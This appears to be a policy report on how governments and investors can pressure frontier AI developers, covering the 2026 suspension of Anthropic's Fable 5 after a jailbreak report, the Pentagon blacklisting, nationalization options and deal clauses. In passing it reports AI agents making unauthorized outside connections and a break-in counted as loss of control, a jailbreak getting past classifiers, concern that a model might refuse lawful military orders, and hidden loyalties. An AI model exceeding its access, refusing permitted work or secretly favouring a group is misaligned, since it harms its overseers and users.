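A government can stretch an existing law instead of waiting for a new one. In June 2026, the Trump administration got Anthropic to switch off its two newest models about a day after the administration heard of a flaw in one of them. Three months earlier, the Pentagon had blacklisted the company for refusing to lift two limits on how the military could use Claude. Anthropic tightened its safeguards within three weeks of the June order, but it still hasn't lifted the two limits.

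### Nearly three weeks without Fable 5

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different protections. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to selected organizations, which use it for defence, because the model is so good at finding and exploiting software weaknesses. The public version, Fable 5, uses smaller AI systems called classifiers to block requests that look dangerous. A jailbreak is a way around such protections.

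Herrera and Nolan's *The week that changed AI* (2026) reconstructs the events from interviews with people on several sides. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) and Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) supply most of the times.

| Date (2026) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners |
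| 11 June | Amazon tells officials that its researchers have found a jailbreak for Fable 5 |
| 12 June, 1 p.m. | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw both models, according to a source at the company |
| 12 June, 5:21 p.m. | The Commerce Department's order arrives |
| 12 June, about 10 p.m. | Both models are off for all customers |
| 26 June | Commerce lets some American organizations use Mythos 5 again |
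| 30 June | Commerce lifts the order |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores access |

The order applied only to foreign nationals, but it led Anthropic to shut out all users. American export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so the order covered foreign residents and even Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, and serving a foreigner by mistake risked the "prompt criminal and civil penalties" that the letter threatened, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). No rule prevented Anthropic from shutting out Americans too, so the safest way to comply that evening was to block everyone. Anthropic's older models remained available.

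Amazon, which is one of Anthropic's largest investors and suppliers and also a competitor, raised the concern. Its researchers found the jailbreak while testing Fable 5, and the company told Anthropic about it. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then mentioned it to White House officials on a call about something else, and they encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Herrera and Nolan report that Jassy told Bessent he was worried about every frontier model, not only Anthropic's. At least five other companies also called officials, according to Axios.

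Nobody has shown that Amazon wanted the models withdrawn. Jeffrey Kessler, head of the export-control bureau BIS, told Congress that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own view of the risk (S&P Global, 2026). Still, a supplier bound by a ten-year contract can tell a government what it knows about a customer's model, and the government can act within hours.

Officials could move this fast partly because they already distrusted Anthropic. The National Security Agency had reportedly pressed for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. The administration had approved a list of 111 organizations for an earlier version of Mythos, and Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. Without that history, a phone call might have led to a few weeks of testing instead of a 90-minute deadline.

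The administration and Anthropic disagree about how dangerous the jailbreak was. David Sacks, who advises the administration, said it could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the technique mainly got Fable 5 to point out software flaws that weaker models could also find. In one case Fable 5 wrote code to exploit a flaw, but every other model Anthropic tested could do the same, including its small Haiku 4.5. Anthropic ran these tests itself, and outsiders could not compare them with the government's evidence because the order gave no details. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting the company.

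### The disputed legal basis

Commerce used an "is-informed" letter, which tells a single company privately that it needs an export licence. The requirement takes effect at once, without public consultation. Just Security notes that the department has sent such letters fairly regularly about chip sales to China. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds for the June order. The first is a 2018 law that allows temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second is a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when a product might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

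Critics doubt that offering Fable 5 to users abroad counts as an export, because users send questions to Anthropic's computers and get answers back while the model's files stay where they are. BIS had long advised that remote use of software, like renting chips, was not an export, and Congress had not yet passed the bill that would give it power over remote access.

In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the law professor Rozenshtein (2026) nevertheless considers the government's theory plausible. Export law covers information that people need to use controlled items, and a model's answers might include instructions for a cyberattack. However, an essay published by Harvard Law Review objects that the letter restricted the models themselves without referring to particular answers.

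Officials also skipped some of the usual checks. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), two Democratic and two Republican House members asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process in the 2018 law. They also asked who would decide when to restore access, and by what criteria. Kessler told Congress in July that no interagency review had taken place and that the law did not require one.

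An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, while Anthropic complied and negotiated. Even a legally doubtful order is effective until a judge blocks it, just as the owner of a printing press can hurt a newspaper before a court can act. A developer that is losing sales every day may lose less money by obeying the order than by fighting it in court, even if it would win.

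### What Anthropic conceded

Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks over 99% of attempts to use the technique Amazon found. The classifier also blocks harmless coding requests more often, and those requests then go to an older model. Anthropic promised to give officials earlier access to powerful new models and their safeguards, to tell them quickly about serious jailbreaks, and to set aside staff and computing power for joint research.

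Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick listed similar commitments when he lifted the order. DW reports that he also reserved the right to reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic failed to meet its commitments or if circumstances changed. This gives the government some power over later models, if it notices a breach.

Much of what Anthropic promised extended work it was already doing. It had tested models with the government for nearly two years, and Amodei had argued days before the order that the government should be able to block dangerous releases. Officials reportedly wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many security experts consider impossible, and the government lifted the order without getting them.

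The order stopped Anthropic from selling its best public model for nearly three weeks, but the lasting damage seems small. During the ban, the forecasting company FutureSearch estimated that in a bad case Anthropic might be worth about $627 billion after 90 days. Once the ban ended, it raised this bad-case figure towards $720 billion, and its central estimate was about $1.1 trillion. In November investors valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion. The same order in the week of the share sale might have cost Anthropic far more.

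### A request to OpenAI

On 26 June, the day Anthropic got partial relief, OpenAI announced that its next model, GPT-5.6, would go first to a small group of partners whose identities it had shared with the government. Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that the administration had pressed OpenAI to limit the release and had approved the partners.

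The administration did not need to send OpenAI an order, because it had made Anthropic withdraw two models two weeks earlier and OpenAI had good reason to believe the administration would do so again. A person familiar with the matter had told Axios that "companies will not screw with the White House." Kessler later said openly that companies now knew BIS could limit the spread of their models if they did not follow the voluntary testing scheme.

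OpenAI complied with the arrangement but said that this kind of access process should not become the long-term default (Gold, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*). Its chief executive, Sam Altman, accepted extensive safety testing but objected to "the government picking the customers", CNA reports. An informal request is hard to challenge in court because the developer has formally agreed to it. A company that the government leaves off the list may never learn why.

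### The Pentagon's two designations

The Pentagon dispute moved much more slowly. AiSeek's *Anthropic Seeks En Banc Review* (2026) dates the original $200 million contract to July 2025. The account of the negotiations comes from Anthropic's court petition, which The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* summarizes.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| July 2025 | Anthropic and the Pentagon sign a $200 million contract |
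| September 2025 | The Pentagon insists on using Claude for "all lawful uses" |
| February 2026 | President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accuse Anthropic of endangering national security |
| 4 March | Hegseth formally designates Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws |
| 27 August | A judge in San Francisco strikes down one designation |
| 25 September | An appeals court in Washington upholds the other by two votes to one |
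| 13 October | Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear the case |
| 18 November | The administration urges the court to refuse |

Anthropic says it agreed to drop all its restrictions on the Pentagon's use of Claude except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous weapons. It argued that AI was not yet reliable enough to control such weapons safely and that domestic surveillance violated fundamental rights.

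The Pentagon responded by designating Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label the government had never before applied to an American company. The designation bars contractors from using Claude in their work for the department. Sherry (2026) reports in *The Pentagon Designated Anthropic as a ‘Supply Chain Risk’* that Anthropic described the scope as very narrow.

Two other orders went much further. Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell cloud services to the Pentagon and computing power to Anthropic. If Hegseth had been able to enforce his order, they might have had to choose between these two very large customers, and Anthropic could have lost much of its compute even if none of them wanted to stop supplying it.

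Judge Rita Lin blocked both orders. She also struck down one of the two designations, finding that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* dates her ruling to 27 August.

The appeals court considered the other designation, which rests on a different law. The majority found it reasonable for the Pentagon to fear that the restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude could stop the model from doing authorized military work. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the judges worried about an "overly constrained" model shutting down during an operation. They accepted that Anthropic might have noble intentions, but held that the law depends on a company's actions, whatever its motives. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain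 Risk* (2026) adds that they had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions, because the law before them did not require a bad motive.

Anthropic argues in its petition that this turns a law against hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor, and that Hegseth skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the administration replies that the case raises no legal question of wide importance. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

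### What the blacklist cost, and whom

Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, but outsiders cannot easily check this because its sales were growing so fast anyway. The contract itself was worth $200 million, about 4% of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, the year it was signed. By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic earned that much in about 26 hours. A government's threat to stop buying from a developer therefore weakens quickly if the developer's other sales keep growing.

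The designation also disrupted the Pentagon, which had to replace a model its staff were using. By mid-June it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models, according to Fortune (2026). That took about 100 days from the formal designation. At the same pace, the rest would take about another 50 days, but it may take longer because the most difficult systems probably come last.

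Anthropic has kept both of its limits. By its own account, it gave up every other restriction during the talks before the designation, so ordinary bargaining got the Pentagon more than the blacklist did. Hegseth also gave Anthropic little reason to concede when he wrote in June that the department had kicked the company out "forever", which implied that conceding would not end the punishment.

| | Order on Fable 5 | Request to OpenAI | Pentagon designations |
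|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Hours | At most a few weeks | About six months from demand to designation |
| Legal footing | A new and disputed reading of export law | No formal order | One struck down, one upheld |
| Who paid | Anthropic and its customers worldwide | OpenAI and customers outside the approved group | Anthropic, the Pentagon and its contractors |
| What the government got | A stricter classifier and closer cooperation | A limited first release | A replacement for Claude, but no change to the two limits |

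The size of the demand probably explains more of the difference than the strength of the pressure. Anthropic already wanted to prevent cyberattacks, so a stricter classifier was inconvenient but didn't conflict with its principles. But it had publicly staked its reputation on the two military limits, and could have lost employees and customers by giving them up. The Commerce Department could also give something back at the end of the talks.

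### Punishing critics and removing safeguards

People who oppose giving governments more power over developers can point to both cases. Their best evidence is Lin's ruling that officials had used a security power to punish a company for its views. The motives behind the Fable 5 order are less clear. The government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other models, although Anthropic said those models could also do what had alarmed officials. Rozenshtein writes that Anthropic could see the order as an overreaction or as part of a vindictive campaign.

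Wang and Gewirtz compare Anthropic's treatment with that of Jack Ma, co-founder of the Chinese company Alibaba. In 2020 Ma criticized regulators in public, and the authorities cancelled the stock-market listing of his company Ant Group. The regulatory campaign that followed spread to most Chinese technology companies. Wang and Gewirtz expected less damage in the United States, and Anthropic's record listing in November supports that expectation so far. Unlike Ma, Anthropic could rely on a judge to strike down an order against it. Wang and Gewirtz also blame AI companies for making frightening claims about their models without a plan to work with the government on the dangers.

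In its dispute, the Pentagon used pressure to try to remove two safeguards, though many people who want outsiders to press developers expect the pressure to produce stronger ones. The government could just as easily use the powers that produced a stricter classifier for Fable 5 against a classifier it found inconvenient, so whether those powers make AI safer depends on who is in office.

The government's reply has some merit. An army cannot plan operations that depend on a tool that might refuse a lawful order partway through, and elected officials have a better claim than a company's founders to decide how the military works. On Fable 5, an administration official told Axios that no other model had reached the level of Mythos, and that any model that did would have to go through the same process. That rule would be consistent if the government applied it, and the request to OpenAI two weeks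 later suggests that it meant to.

But the reply does not justify everything the government did. If the Pentagon could not accept Anthropic's limits, it could have ended the contract and bought from a competitor. Barring contractors from any business with Anthropic did nothing further to make the Pentagon's own systems reliable. The ruling in Washington makes abuse harder to prevent, since officials acting in bad faith could defend a designation by pointing to something the company really does. Requiring the government to publish its criteria, give the company notice and let it respond would help more than a court's inquiry into motives. Anthropic itself wants the government to have the power to block unsafe releases under a transparent process set out in law.

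### How the state's power could fade

Neither measure goes as far as seizing a company or directing its work under the Defense Production Act, and neither would stop a developer from using its own model. The June order did affect Anthropic's research by barring foreign staff from Mythos 5 until 26 June and from Fable 5 until the end of the month. Rozenshtein points out that this could shut out the researchers needed to fix the problem. But American staff could still use the models, and such an order would affect research less if AI did more of the work and the company needed fewer people. A developer in that position could lose all its customers for a month and still improve its next model on schedule.

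The government also finds it harder to ban a model that it has come to depend on. When Anthropic switched off Mythos 5, American organizations that defend power grids, banks and other critical systems lost a tool for finding their own weaknesses. They were among the first to get it back. The Pentagon could replace Claude because other developers sell comparable models and were willing to supply them. If one developer pulled far ahead, or if agencies built years of work around a single model, a ban would do the government much more harm. Officials can slow this loss of power by keeping a second supplier ready, as developers do with chips.

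The June order cut off access for businesses and governments in allied countries without warning or any remedy under their contracts, according to *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026). The paper advises smaller countries to negotiate guarantees of access and to keep open-weight models in reserve. Anyone can download and run such a model's files, so no government can switch off every copy.

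These substitutes are improving but do not yet match the strongest closed models. In July 2026, British and American government testers examined Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. It broke all the way through a simulated company network in one of ten attempts, while the strongest closed models, running without their usual safeguards, succeeded in six or seven. Kimi K3's safeguards did not prevent these attempts. As the gap closes, withdrawing an American model will deny attackers less capability and send more foreign customers to developers that Washington cannot order to stop.

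## Nationalization and public ownership stakes

A government can stop a developer from selling a model by ordering its withdrawal, but to decide what the developer builds next, it needs some control over the company. Nationalization usually means that a state takes a company from its owners. A state can also gain much of the same control gradually while the owners keep their shares, which many writers call soft nationalization. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* argues that this is already happening in the United States. It predicts that frontier developers will become like defence contractors, which are privately owned but have to report to the government and serve it first in a crisis.

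| Form of control | Legal basis | Precedent | What the government could decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priority contract | Defense Production Act | Medical supplies in the COVID-19 pandemic | Whose orders the company fills first |
| Embedded officials | A law, licence or contract | Inspectors stationed at American nuclear plants | Nothing directly, but it learns of problems early |
| Passive stake | A deal with the company | Intel, 2025 | Almost nothing |
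| Golden share | A condition of an official approval | U.S. Steel, 2025 | Whether to veto certain listed decisions |
| Majority ownership | A law that provides the money | General Motors, 2009 | Who sits on the board and runs the company |
| Seizure | A law, plus compensation | The railroads, 1917 | Everything, including daily operations |

### Control without a takeover

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president make companies fill defence orders before those of other customers, which could give the military priority for scarce chips or a developer's existing models. It is less clear that the Act could make a developer build something new. In early 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use the Act to change Anthropic's terms of service. *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, by jhallard, a former engineer at a frontier developer, describes what might follow. Anthropic hands over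 Claude, but the model refuses some military requests because it was trained to. The Pentagon then needs Anthropic to train a different model, which the law may not require the company to do.

The Act also depends on Congress renewing it. Taxpayers for Common Sense, which monitors federal spending, counts at least two lapses in the past 40 years, the latest in October and November 2025. During a lapse, agencies cannot sign new priority contracts, though existing ones continue, according to Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*. Most of the Act's powers were due to expire again on 30 September 2026. A House bill would extend them by five years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*.

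Officials embedded in an AI company could let a government react faster, since they would not have to wait for the company to report a problem. But they would need a separate legal power to stop anything. Anthropic has so far done the reverse, placing some of its engineers at the National Security Agency.

The US government's deal with Intel shows how a government can get a passive stake in a company. In August 2025 President Trump called for the resignation of Intel's chief executive. Days later he announced that the government would take about 10% of the company in return for $8.9 billion in subsidies, which it had awarded under earlier programmes but not yet paid. The government got no board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. Frontier developers receive few such subsidies, so the government has less to offer them in return for shares.

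The government got its golden share in U.S. Steel because the Japanese company Nippon Steel needed its approval to buy the steelmaker. The share lets the president veto decisions such as moving the headquarters or closing certain plants. A golden share in an AI developer could cover the release of a model or the transfer of its files abroad. But no foreign company is buying OpenAI or Anthropic, so the government would need some other approval to bargain with.

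A government can most easily get majority ownership of a company when the company is failing. General Motors had no other lender in 2009, and the US Treasury ended up with about 61% of the shares. A developer that couldn't pay its compute bills might have to accept similar terms.

### What a president can seize

In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The companies sued, and in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* the Supreme Court ruled six to three that Truman needed authority from Congress. The companies got their mills back less than two months after losing them. Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion set out a test that courts still use. A president's power is strongest when Congress has authorized an action, uncertain when Congress has been silent,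 and weakest when the president acts against its will.

A president who wanted to seize an AI developer would have fewer laws to rely on than Truman had in 1952. The Defense Production Act then contained a power to requisition property, which Truman's lawyers considered too slow to use. Congress let that power expire in 1953, and a court might conclude that Congress did not want presidents to have it. A 1948 military conscription law still lets the president take over a plant that refuses certain military orders, but no court has decided whether the law covers AI models.

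If Congress authorized a seizure, the Fifth Amendment would require "just compensation", which is normally the market price. For Anthropic, that would be about $1.5 trillion, roughly a fifth of what the federal government spends in a year. The government would also take on the company's spending commitments.

### Taking only the votes

Porcaro (2026), in *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?*, suggests a cheaper way to take control of a company. In his example, a company has 100 million shares worth $2 each. The government could take them all for $200 million, or control the company by taking 51% for $102 million. Control and ownership are much more separate at Anthropic, because the special shares held by its founders and its trust control the board but carry no claim to profits. Porcaro argues that if the government took only those shares, it might owe far less than the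 company is worth.

It is hard to say how much less the government would owe. Courts generally ask what the owner has lost. Alphabet's non-voting shares trade at a slight discount to its voting shares, which suggests that votes are worth little. If control of Anthropic were worth 1% of the company, the government would owe $15 billion. But an ordinary Alphabet voting share doesn't give its owner control of the company, and buyers of whole companies often pay 20% or more above the market price. At 20%, the government would owe $300 billion.

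Anthropic's other shareholders could also sue, arguing that the government had effectively taken their shares too. Porcaro thinks their case would be weaker if the government ran the business much as before. But his examples include a war and a dangerous new technology, and a government that acted for such reasons would probably want to change a great deal. It might have to pay more if it made greater use of its control.

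A company could prepare for such a seizure. Founders' shares often lose their extra votes when they change hands, and a charter could cancel the votes of any share taken by force, though a court might not enforce this against the government. Government-appointed directors would still have legal duties to the company. Porcaro accepts that shareholders could invoke *Youngstown* if the president acted alone.

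Still, he has found a weakness in companies that give a few people control. He notes that Mark Zuckerberg owns about 13% of Meta but controls 61% of its votes. Taking Zuckerberg's shares would mean paying for that 13%, whereas Anthropic's two special shares have no economic value of their own.

### What the government would have afterwards

A government that nationalized Anthropic could quickly copy its model files. Running the models and training their successors would be harder, because Anthropic rents most of its computing power from other companies, which the government would also have to direct. Anthropic's researchers could also leave, and California doesn't enforce contracts that stop employees from joining a competitor.

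In jhallard's scenario, a model the government obtains falls behind the best closed models within three months. When the government forces the company to retrain it, the work takes twice as long as usual, and three or four important people leave within a month. Investors then worry about political interference, and the government has to guarantee the company's compute commitments. In return, the government demands board seats and more classified work, which slows research further, and it ends up controlling a company that is no longer among the leaders.

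The scenario is invented, and a real takeover could go better. Researchers might want to help in a war, and if the government took over every leading American developer, those who left would have fewer places to go. But most of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave in November 2023, so a government would have to take the risk of researchers quitting seriously.

If AI did most of the research, a government that seized the model and the chips would lose much less when staff resigned. Automation therefore makes seizure more useful to the government, though it may weaken the leverage of investors and customers.

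### Why the threat may be worth more

Seizing a company could destroy much of what the government wants from it, so the government may get more by threatening to do so. In September 2025, U.S. Steel reportedly dropped a plan to stop processing steel at an Illinois plant after the administration said it would use its golden share, so the government didn't need to cast a veto.

Suppose a developer's owners see a 10% chance of a seizure that would cost them half the company's value. Their expected loss is 5% of the company's value, so it would be worth giving the government a stake of up to 5% if that removed the danger completely. If they see only a 1% chance, they should offer no more than 0.5%.

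Seizure is not a very believable threat at the moment. A draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn mentions possible nationalization of superintelligence, but Trump firmly rejected nationalizing frontier developers in an autumn interview with Time, according to TGCOM24's *IA, ora le azioni in Borsa fanno gola a Donald Trump*. He has instead threatened them with prosecutors, saying "If they do bad things, I have a DOJ, I have an FBI," as News' *Trump cites Justice Department, FBI as guardrails against artificial intelligence risks* (2026) reports. An investigation is more believable because the president needs no new law, pays no compensation, and can more easily use it against a company he dislikes.

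### Proposals for a public stake

In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to give the public a half stake in the largest AI companies. Two weeks later, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the government a 5% stake. Both proposals go beyond the Intel deal, which covers a single company.

| | Sanders's bill | OpenAI's idea | Intel deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stake | 50% | 5% | About 10% |
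| How the government gets it | A one-time tax, paid in stock | A donation | In return for $8.9 billion |
| Companies | Those with at least $200 million a year in AI sales | Leading American developers | Intel |
| Control | Votes and board seats | Not settled | No board seat |
| Stage | Introduced in Congress | Early talks | Agreed in August 2025 |

Sanders's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* would give companies 90 days after enactment to hand over the stock and separate their AI business from everything else. A seven-member commission, with no more than four members from one party, would manage the shares. The president would nominate its members from a list provided by Congress. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026), the commission would have to vote for goals such as public safety and worker welfare even when this hurt the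 company financially. With half the votes, the commission could block a proposal but would need support from other shareholders to pass one.

Sanders estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion and could pay out 5% a year, or $350 billion, which is a little over $1,000 for each American. But Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) reports that the fund could not sell its shares, so the money would have to come from dividends, and Sanders acknowledged that many AI companies are not profitable. At a value of $1.5 trillion, Anthropic would have to pay all its shareholders $75 billion a year to provide a 5% dividend, which is more than its annualized revenue of $68 billion in the third quarter of 2026. The plan is therefore doubtful as a source of income, at least for now. It is stronger as a plan for control, since it would give a public body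 a say in decisions about models that a developer uses only internally.

The bill has little chance while Trump is president, because the Democrats' new majorities are too small to override a veto. Any deal on OpenAI's proposal might also need an act of Congress, and the talks were "conceptual", according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026). OpenAI wanted other leading developers to give up 5% stakes too. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that Anthropic had not discussed government ownership (CoinGape, *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*). When asked about stakes in the two companies, Trump said, "I might. Maybe I could do that" (Stan, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*, 2026).

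OpenAI's shares would go into a fund like the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests the state's oil wealth and pays residents a dividend. *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that officials had been discussing the idea with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, for over a year when the offer became public. The timing makes it look like an attempt to win goodwill, because the government had just restricted new models from OpenAI and Anthropic. At OpenAI's November valuation of $1.25 trillion, 5% would be worth $62.5 billion.

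### Shareholder and regulator

Supporters of a public stake argue that taxpayers should share in AI's profits because they funded much of the early research behind it and will bear many of its social harms. Kalash adds that a small stake could make the public see developers as more legitimate. He wants an independent fund to hold the shares, which would carry few or no votes, and he wants the companies to remain subject to competition and safety law. India may offer an early example, since its government could reportedly take a small stake in the developer Sarvam AI in return for supporting it.

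Adam Thierer opposes both takeovers and small stakes. In R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he argues that officials who co-own AI systems would end up deciding which companies deserve support and which technical approaches to develop. In a market, competition and failure settle these questions. He prefers to address concerns about AI with broad taxes and general regulations. His objection is strong against Sanders's commission, whose members would vote on company decisions, but weaker against a passive fund that buys the same percentage of every developer. Such a fund would do little to make AI safer, however.

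A stake also gives the government a reason to be lenient with a company. If Anthropic is worth $1.5 trillion and a new safety rule would lower its value by 10%, a government with a 5% stake would lose $7.5 billion, and one with 50% would lose $75 billion. Federal corporate tax already takes 21% of taxable profits, so the government gains from profitable AI companies even without a stake. But tax revenue comes from the whole economy, whereas a stake ties the government to particular companies and has a market value that politicians can boast about. Trump has claimed that the Intel stake made $60 billion.

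The federal government owned stakes in 41 companies by December 2026, according to an analysis by the libertarian Cato Institute cited in CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. Trump was reportedly considering a government stake in Nvidia, whose shares he also owns personally. The administration built this portfolio without congressional approval, and Democrats have said they want to investigate it. The administration has no formal public wealth fund to keep the shares away from the officials who regulate the companies. An executive order cannot create one, according to a Cato analyst quoted in Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*.

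### How China controls its developers

China can influence its developers without owning them. The Cairo Review calls this "state steering". Officials can require developers to register their models, and can also review their security, allocate computing power and decide what state-owned companies buy. Beijing did not need board seats to tell developers to run finished models mainly on Chinese processors.

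The Chinese state also uses very small stakes. In 2021 a state-backed company took 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and got the right to appoint one of its three directors. This is closer to a golden share than to the American stake in Intel, which is ten times as large but doesn't include the right to appoint a director.

Beijing has reasons not to seize a developer. China's AI industry depends on ambitious engineers and competition between private companies, and a state-run developer could lose its best people and fall behind. The Cairo Review expects harsher measures only in unusual circumstances, such as a conflict over Taiwan or an indispensable company that resists official guidance. Even then, officials would probably first tighten licences and place more party members inside the company. An American president who wanted the same control would need new laws or the companies'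 consent for much of it.

### Would this power outlast money and chips?

A state can tax or seize a developer that no longer needs investors or outside chip suppliers, as long as the developer has people and data centres on its territory. A government's coercive power should therefore outlast commercial pressure, though it could weaken well before any company could resist force.

Seizing a developer with full compensation gets more expensive as the developer grows. Anthropic's valuation rose from $965 billion in the spring of 2026 to about $1.5 trillion in November, which would have added more than $500 billion to the cost of seizing the company. Congress could borrow the money or try to take only the control shares, but either would be controversial.

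Delay may be a bigger problem, because Congress would probably have to pass a law first. The Cairo Review lists several events that might push Washington towards direct control, including a dangerous new capability, a Chinese breakthrough and a training run that officials discover too late. Any of these could happen when little time is left to act. An emergency order would be faster, but *Youngstown* makes it easier to challenge.

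A developer that gained decisive capability would escape even this power, unless the government seized the developer first. If the government did so, courts, Congress and voters might lose their power over it. For people who fear government abuse, a late seizure could be as dangerous as no seizure.

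## What to demand, and how to write it into deals

A government, investor or compute supplier that cannot take over a developer can still attach a condition to a deal. Good chances to do so may come only once every few years, so it helps to decide in advance what to ask for and how to word it.

### Five kinds of demand

| Demand | What it protects | What it costs the developer | How a breach would come to light |
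|---|---|---|---|
| Information about internal models, compute and incidents | Outsiders' time to react | Staff time, possible leaks and lawsuits | Suppliers' records, employees, later investigations |
| Access for outside evaluators | The accuracy of that information | Some secrecy and some delay | The evaluators report what they could not see |
| Limits on pace | Time to find and fix dangerous behaviour | Revenue, and perhaps its lead | Compute records, but only in part |
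| A share of the gains | People who own no part of the developer | Nothing until profits are enormous | Audited accounts |
| Limits on power | Everyone's say in how they are governed | Little money, but its leaders lose options | Possibly too late |

The other demands depend on information, because an investor who doesn't know that a model exists cannot ask anyone to test it. A useful clause would make the developer report the models it uses only internally, how much compute each large training run takes, and its incidents. Cloud companies can check the compute figures against their own records.

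Incidents are harder to check, because the developer usually decides which ones are serious. OpenAI's engineers saw some of their agents' unauthorized traffic in May 2026 but did not grasp its wider significance until an audit in July, as Rosenbacke and colleagues recount. If OpenAI had promised to report serious incidents within 72 hours, the 72 hours would have started in July. If it had promised to report any unauthorized connection to an outside system, they would have started in May, though investors would also have received many reports of harmless connections. California sued OpenAI in November, and the state's attorney general says the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. If he is right, investors would have learned far more from a complete list than from the few cases that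 became public.

Limits on pace would burden a developer the most. A contract could cap the compute for a single run, set a minimum time between models or require people to supervise AI that does research. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up, though he does not want them to stop training. In November he proposed that a law include "speed limits" to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) reports that he compares such an international limit to the SALT treaties on nuclear missiles and thinks it is barely possible.

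Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest, more modestly, that a developer publish how long each model took to build and how long an independent team took to check it, and say in advance which checks it must finish before the next step. If a developer builds a model every two months and the only outside team needs three months to review one, after a year there are six models and four reviews, and the backlog keeps growing. The paper treats such a gap as a warning sign and not as a measure of safety, since a long review can still be a bad one.

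A developer that accepts a limit alone may lose customers and researchers to its rivals. Amodei therefore wants companies in democratic countries to adopt limits together, but competition law may forbid some forms of coordination, so those would need the government's help. Breaches would also be hard to detect, because a cloud company can tell when a developer uses more chips than it promised but not when better algorithms let it move faster on the same chips.

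### Gains and power

A developer gives up very little today by promising a share of profits it may never make. *The Windfall Clause* (2020), by O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, proposes that AI companies commit in advance to give away part of any profits so large that only a transformative breakthrough could produce them. The share rises as the company's profits grow as a percentage of world output.

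Suppose a developer promises 1% of any profits between 0.1% and 1% of world output, and 20% of profits above that. World output is about $120 trillion, so the first bracket runs from $120 billion to $1.2 trillion. On a profit of $2 trillion the developer would owe

0.01 × $1,080 billion + 0.20 × $800 billion ≈ $171 billion,

which is about 8.5% of its profit. On a profit of $100 billion it would owe nothing.

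A promise based on profit needs a careful definition of profit. Accounting rules can produce a huge loss for a company that roughly breaks even, as they did with Anthropic's convertible notes in 2026. A company could also reinvest everything it earns or move profits to a subsidiary the clause doesn't cover. A promise based on revenue or on the value of the company's shares would be harder to avoid. None of these versions would make AI safer or prevent a developer with decisive capability from refusing to pay.

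Limits on power address that danger more directly. One demand is that nobody give a model hidden loyalties, meaning it appears to serve all its users but secretly favours one person or group. Another is that nobody at the developer use its AI to seize control of a company or a state. An honest developer would lose almost no revenue by agreeing to either.

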